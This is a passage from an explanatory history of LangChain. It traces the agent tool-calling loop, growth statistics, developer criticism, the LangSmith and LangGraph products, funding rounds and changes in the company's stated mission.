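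Other providers later added the feature, now usually called tool calling, but the loop stayed the same. According to LangChain's docs, the feature is meant to produce valid tool calls more reliably than free text does. LangChain's troubleshooting page *OUTPUT PARSING FAILURE* suggests using it instead of a parser where possible.

For version 1.0 in October 2025, the company rebuilt LangChain around that loop, which Chase described as "the core tool-calling loop that is now synonymous with 'agents'". The new version also lets developers add code to control what goes into the prompt at each step, which was difficult with the ready-made agents of 2022.

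Chase looked back on these changes in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*. In ordinary software all the logic is in the code, Chase said, but with an agent "a large part of it comes from the model". A developer therefore has to run an agent to find out what it will do, and by step 14 the prompt contains whatever the previous 13 steps added.

The November 2022 loop was about twenty lines of code, and it already left the model to decide whether to search for a tennis player or raise a number to a power. Chase divided the years since then into three periods. At first, models only continued text, and people mostly built single prompts and chains. Then providers trained models to call tools, but developers still had to guide them through many of the decisions. Around the middle of 2025, by Chase's estimate, models became good enough to run in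 a loop and make those decisions themselves.

Chase said of the first period that "it wasn't even possible to do anything that complicated". In the Olivia Wilde example, a text-only model made three tool calls in a row and reached the right answer, so the loop could work in 2022. But Chase had chosen that example for a tutorial, and said the following April that most agents still went "off the rails a bunch".

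## Why did LangChain spread after ChatGPT, and how did its purpose change?

LangChain spread quickly even though its early agents were unreliable. According to the Latent Space hosts, it first became popular for something simpler, answering questions about a user's documents. The main figures for its growth are:

| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | More than 20,000 GitHub stars and 350 contributors | LangChain |
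| September 2023 | More than 60,000 GitHub stars | Latent Space |
| October 2024 | 4,000 contributors and more than 130 million downloads in total | Chase |
| October 2025 | 80 million downloads a month | Chase |

At the 2025 rate, LangChain got more downloads in two months than in its first two years. Nexithon Technologies' *LangChain Raised $300M at a $3B Valuation* (2026) gives a second-hand figure of 350 million a month for November 2026. It also isn't always clear which packages a figure covers. On the day Chase gave 80 million, Sonya Huang of Sequoia gave 90 million in *LangChain*. Huang's number may include the company's other free packages, since Deutscher (2026) applies it to the open-source tools as a group in *AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment*.

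None of these numbers measures how many people used LangChain for real work. A GitHub star is a bookmark that users rarely remove. The Latent Space hosts called adding LangChain to a project and then removing it a "common experience", and a developer who did that would usually still be counted in the stars. Downloads include every automatic installation. If a team's test system downloads the package 50 times a day (an invented figure), it adds about 1,000 downloads in a working month. Chase wrote in October 2025 of a community of "over a million developers", which could mean as many as 80 downloads per developer per month, and hardly anyone installs a package that often by hand.

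Chase said in September 2023 that the project also had almost no data on which parts people used, and that the team relied on the questions and problems users brought to it. His views about what attracted users are therefore informed guesses.

### Why developers chose LangChain

After ChatGPT launched, many more developers wanted to build something with a language model. Chase wrote in October 2025 that after the launch "everything for langchain changed". But ChatGPT raised interest in every tool of this kind, so its publicity doesn't explain why LangChain was ahead of the others. *Updates on 2023/2/28* (2023), a developer's note from three months after the launch, mentions dozens of startups and open-source libraries with similar offerings and names LangChain as the best known.

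LangChain added a conversation feature a week before ChatGPT came out. Until OpenAI released its chat API in March 2023, the feature saved developers from managing the conversation history themselves, which probably helped LangChain a lot that winter. But it can't explain why LangChain's GitHub stars tripled between April and September. By then, developers could just add each new message to a list and send the list to OpenAI.

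Chase credited the ready-made chains, which he called "probably the part that got people using it the most". With them, a beginner could build a working demonstration before understanding any of the parts. For questions about a folder of documents, LangChain had a chain that did most of the retrieval work in a few lines of code. Chase later put the number at five, which is consistent with LangChain's first package page, where the self-ask example takes five lines and the maths example four. By April 2023 the package had about 20 chains and more than 50 document loaders, which read data from different sources.

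The team also added support for new products quickly. Chase recalled supporting OpenAI's chat models and function calling within about a day of each release. By October 2024, LangChain supported more than 70 model providers, up from about three at the start, and had over 700 integrations in total. The company could not have written all of these itself. In September 2023 it had 12 people, including the founders, and between 2,000 and 3,000 open issues on GitHub, plus 300 or 400 proposed changes waiting for review.

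Outside contributors did much of the work, which probably helped LangChain keep growing. The maker of a new database had a reason to write an integration because LangChain already had users, and each integration gave other developers a reason to choose LangChain. The Latent Space hosts noticed a similar effect with tutorials: newcomers often started with LangChain because it was the package most likely to have a working guide for what they wanted to build.

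The ready-made chains seem the best explanation of why people tried LangChain instead of something else. Chase also emphasized ease of use in October 2024, when he said the package "took off because it gave developers an easy entry point". A year later, he gave ChatGPT more prominence. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since ChatGPT brought in developers who needed an easy place to start.

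### The company

Chase founded the company with Ankush Gola, whom he has called "a much better engineer than me". The Latent Space hosts say it was incorporated in January 2023, while Chase says he and Gola started it in February. Both may be right, because founders often register a company before they start working there, and Chase was at Robust Intelligence until January.

In April 2023 the company announced $10 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark. The company said the money would help it keep up with users, who had more than 400 issues open on GitHub. The Latent Space hosts also mention a rumoured second round that month, of $20–25 million from Sequoia. The following February, the company disclosed a $25 million round led by Sequoia, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026).

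### The criticism of July 2023

By that summer many developers had moved beyond demonstrations, and some were annoyed. A developer with the username LASR wrote the top comment in a Hacker News thread called "LangChain is pointless". Lin's *LangChain is pointless* reproduces the comment and dates it to 8 July.

LASR's team had spent several months building features with long chains of model calls. LASR wrote that connecting the steps was about 5% of the work, and the other 95% was tuning the prompts and formatting the data. Even a line break could affect output quality. Each feature needed its own handwritten prompts, so the team could reuse almost nothing from one feature in the next. The team had built an internal version of LangChain and then torn it down. LASR thought the models of the time couldn't support reusable parts, and didn't blame bad engineering in either case.

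The team had also stopped letting the model choose the next step, because the program tended to finish too early or get stuck in a loop. Instead, the team fixed the order of the steps in advance, which is close to Chase's own advice to start with chains. Chase agreed that prompts and data were "really big pain points", but thought connecting the steps was perhaps a little more than 5% of the work.

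LASR was probably right about prompts, as Chase admitted, but LangChain can still be useful to developers who want to switch models or databases. LASR's team used only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both from OpenAI, so being able to switch providers was of little use to them.

Another complaint was that LangChain put unnecessary wrappers around simple calls. One of the Latent Space hosts told Chase that "sometimes I can just do this in like 10 lines of code". This was fair for the simplest jobs. In mid-2023, translating one sentence into French took about as much code with LangChain as with OpenAI's own library, and the developer also had to learn several extra classes.

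Chase accepted this, saying that using the provider's API directly is "the cleanest and simplest thing to do" for anyone who only wants to call a model. LangChain was for larger applications, which need some extra layers. Chase compared the dispute to the long argument over object-relational mappers, which let programmers work with a database without writing SQL. Some programmers find them very helpful, while others prefer to write the SQL.

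That was a good answer to people making single calls, but many of the critics were building the larger applications that Chase had in mind. The Hacker News user fbrncci, who worked with LangChain every day, wanted an assistant with document search, tools and memory for long conversations. fbrncci wrote that it would probably be more stable in plain Python, and that LangChain became more of a risk as the application grew.

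Part of the trouble was that ready-made chains contain prompts that the developer didn't write and may never have seen. If a bank wants its document chatbot to be more formal, for example, its developer has to find the chain's prompt and work out how to replace it without changing any wording that the rest of the chain relies on. Poor documentation made this harder. Chase told the Latent Space hosts that the prompts needed to be more visible, and that the company had reorganised the documentation to separate the basic parts from the ready-made applications. The pipe notation also made prompts easier to see.

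Some users left anyway. Octomind explained in *Why we no longer use LangChain for building our AI agents* that LangChain helped at first, when the company's needs were simple and matched the package's assumptions, but that its high-level parts later made Octomind's code harder to work with.

In 2023 Chase had said that it was hard to balance power and ease of use. In October 2025 he went further, writing that LangChain had "traded power for ease of use". He said the interfaces that helped people get started were "getting in the way" when they tried to customise them for real products. The chains probably did most to spread LangChain, but they also caused many of the complaints. Chase listed other problems from that time, including outdated documentation, conflicts with other packages and breaking changes, which are updates that stop existing programs from working.

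### LangSmith and LangGraph

Chase announced LangSmith on 18 July 2023, ten days after LASR's comment. The team had already been working on it for months, so it can't have started as a reply to LASR. Chase traces LangSmith to conversations with early users, who kept saying that models were too unreliable for real products.

Once a developer changes three settings, LangSmith records the input and output of each step in a LangChain program. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer the wrong deadline for returning a coat, the developer can check the record to see whether the search found the wrong policy or the model misread the right one. After correcting the prompt, the developer can add the customer's question to a set of tests for future versions.

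Those tests still need someone to judge the answers. LASR's team did all the judging by hand and found that partly automatic methods didn't work. Chase thought a second model could at least do the first sorting, so that a person might read 10 examples instead of 100, but he didn't trust its exact scores.

LangSmith, the company's commercial product, also works without LangChain. This benefits the company because developers who stop using the free package can still pay for LangSmith.

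LangGraph was a more direct response to the criticism. The team began it in summer 2023 and launched it in January 2024. It has no hidden prompts, and the developer decides exactly how the program moves between steps, including where it can loop back or branch. The program can also stop and wait for a person, for example before it sends a refund. Chase has said it takes longer to learn than LangChain. That left a need for something simpler, and since October 2025 LangChain 1.0 has offered a ready-made agent loop that runs on LangGraph.

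### From composability to control

Chase and the company also changed how they described LangChain's purpose. The October 2022 slogan was about composability, a way of building applications. In April 2023 the company described the applications themselves, saying the best ones would be "data-aware" (connected to other sources of data) and "agentic" (able to interact with their environment).

By September 2023 Chase was calling LangChain a framework for "context-aware reasoning applications". Chase admitted this was "a bit of a mouthful", but found the earlier phrase, a framework for building LLM applications, too vague to help the team decide what to work on. The new wording was similar to April's. "Context-aware" means roughly the same as "data-aware", and "reasoning" includes an agent's choice of what to do next, although Chase also used it for smaller decisions such as how to write a database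 query.

By October 2025 LangChain's stated aim was to help people build reliable agents. The company had raised $125 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, which LangChain (2025) said would pay for a "platform for agent engineering". The new aim was a bigger change because earlier descriptions were about what an application could do, not whether it worked. Chase presented reliability as the idea behind the company from the beginning. The April 2023 announcement offers some support for this, since the company said there that applications were still hard to create and maintain, particularly once real customers were using them. But its stated goal then was to help developers build "useful applications", and agents were only one part of that.

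In November 2026 the company raised another $300 million at a $3 billion valuation. CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, led the round. In the headline of its press release, published in German as *LangChain sammelt 300 Mio. US-Dollar ein* (2026), LangChain said that every company should be able to have its own AI. Dina (2026), in *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation, led by CapitalG*, quotes Chase saying that companies should be free to choose their models, control their data and infrastructure, and keep improving their agents.

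This is partly a sales pitch. The money is for LangSmith, which more than 7,000 organisations use, according to the company. Nexithon Technologies points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft now offer their own agent tools. A company that doesn't sell models can more easily promise customers a free choice of them. The part about infrastructure is less clear-cut, because in August 2026 LangChain launched Managed Deep Agents, a service that runs the infrastructure for customers. Customers may well be happy to hand over that work, but they then have a different kind of control than if they ran the infrastructure themselves.

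Still, Chase's point about choosing models dates from the first release, not the funding round, and it is probably the most consistent part of the story.

### Did the mission stay the same?

Chase claimed in October 2024 that LangChain's mission "from the beginning" was to make it as easy as possible to build "context-aware, agentic applications". As evidence, Chase cited its "original tagline", to "connect LLMs to external sources of computation and data".

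The tagline on the first package page reads "Building applications with LLMs through composability". A few lines further down, Chase wrote that the real power comes from combining models with "other sources of computation or knowledge". His 2024 version of the tagline is close to that sentence, so he seems to have remembered the idea correctly but mistaken it for the tagline.

Chase also said that the tagline came before the term "agent" but essentially described one. It came before the term only within LangChain, which still used "routing chain" for its loop in November 2022. Yao and colleagues had already used "agent" in the ReAct paper in October 2022. The tagline Chase remembered also doesn't specifically describe an agent, since it fits a fixed chain such as LLM Math just as well. The first release did include two agents in Chase's later sense, NatBot and self-ask, but Chase hadn't made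 agents the purpose of the package.

The claim is therefore fair for the general idea of connecting models to other software, but much less fair for most of the company's current work. The first package page has nothing about testing, reliability or running an application for customers. Chase acknowledged much of this in the same 2024 post, writing that developers in 2022 mainly needed an easy way to learn and get started, and that two years later the harder problem was making applications that worked reliably.
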